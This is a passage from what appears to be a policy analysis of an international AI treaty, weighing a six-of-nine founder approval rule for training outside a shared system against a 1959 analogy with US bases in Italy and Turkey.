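Forethought could fix part of this by making training outside the shared system a major decision and by writing into the treaty its proposal that six of the nine founders must agree to such decisions. Any four allies could then refuse permission for an American substitute. The United States could still abandon the shared system but could not lawfully replace it alone, so the allies would have something close to the veto on removal that Italy and Turkey lacked. To enforce the rule, they would also need keys on the new chips or control over the supplies. The United States would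 have to give up the right to run its own frontier programme, a much larger concession than it made to either host in 1959.
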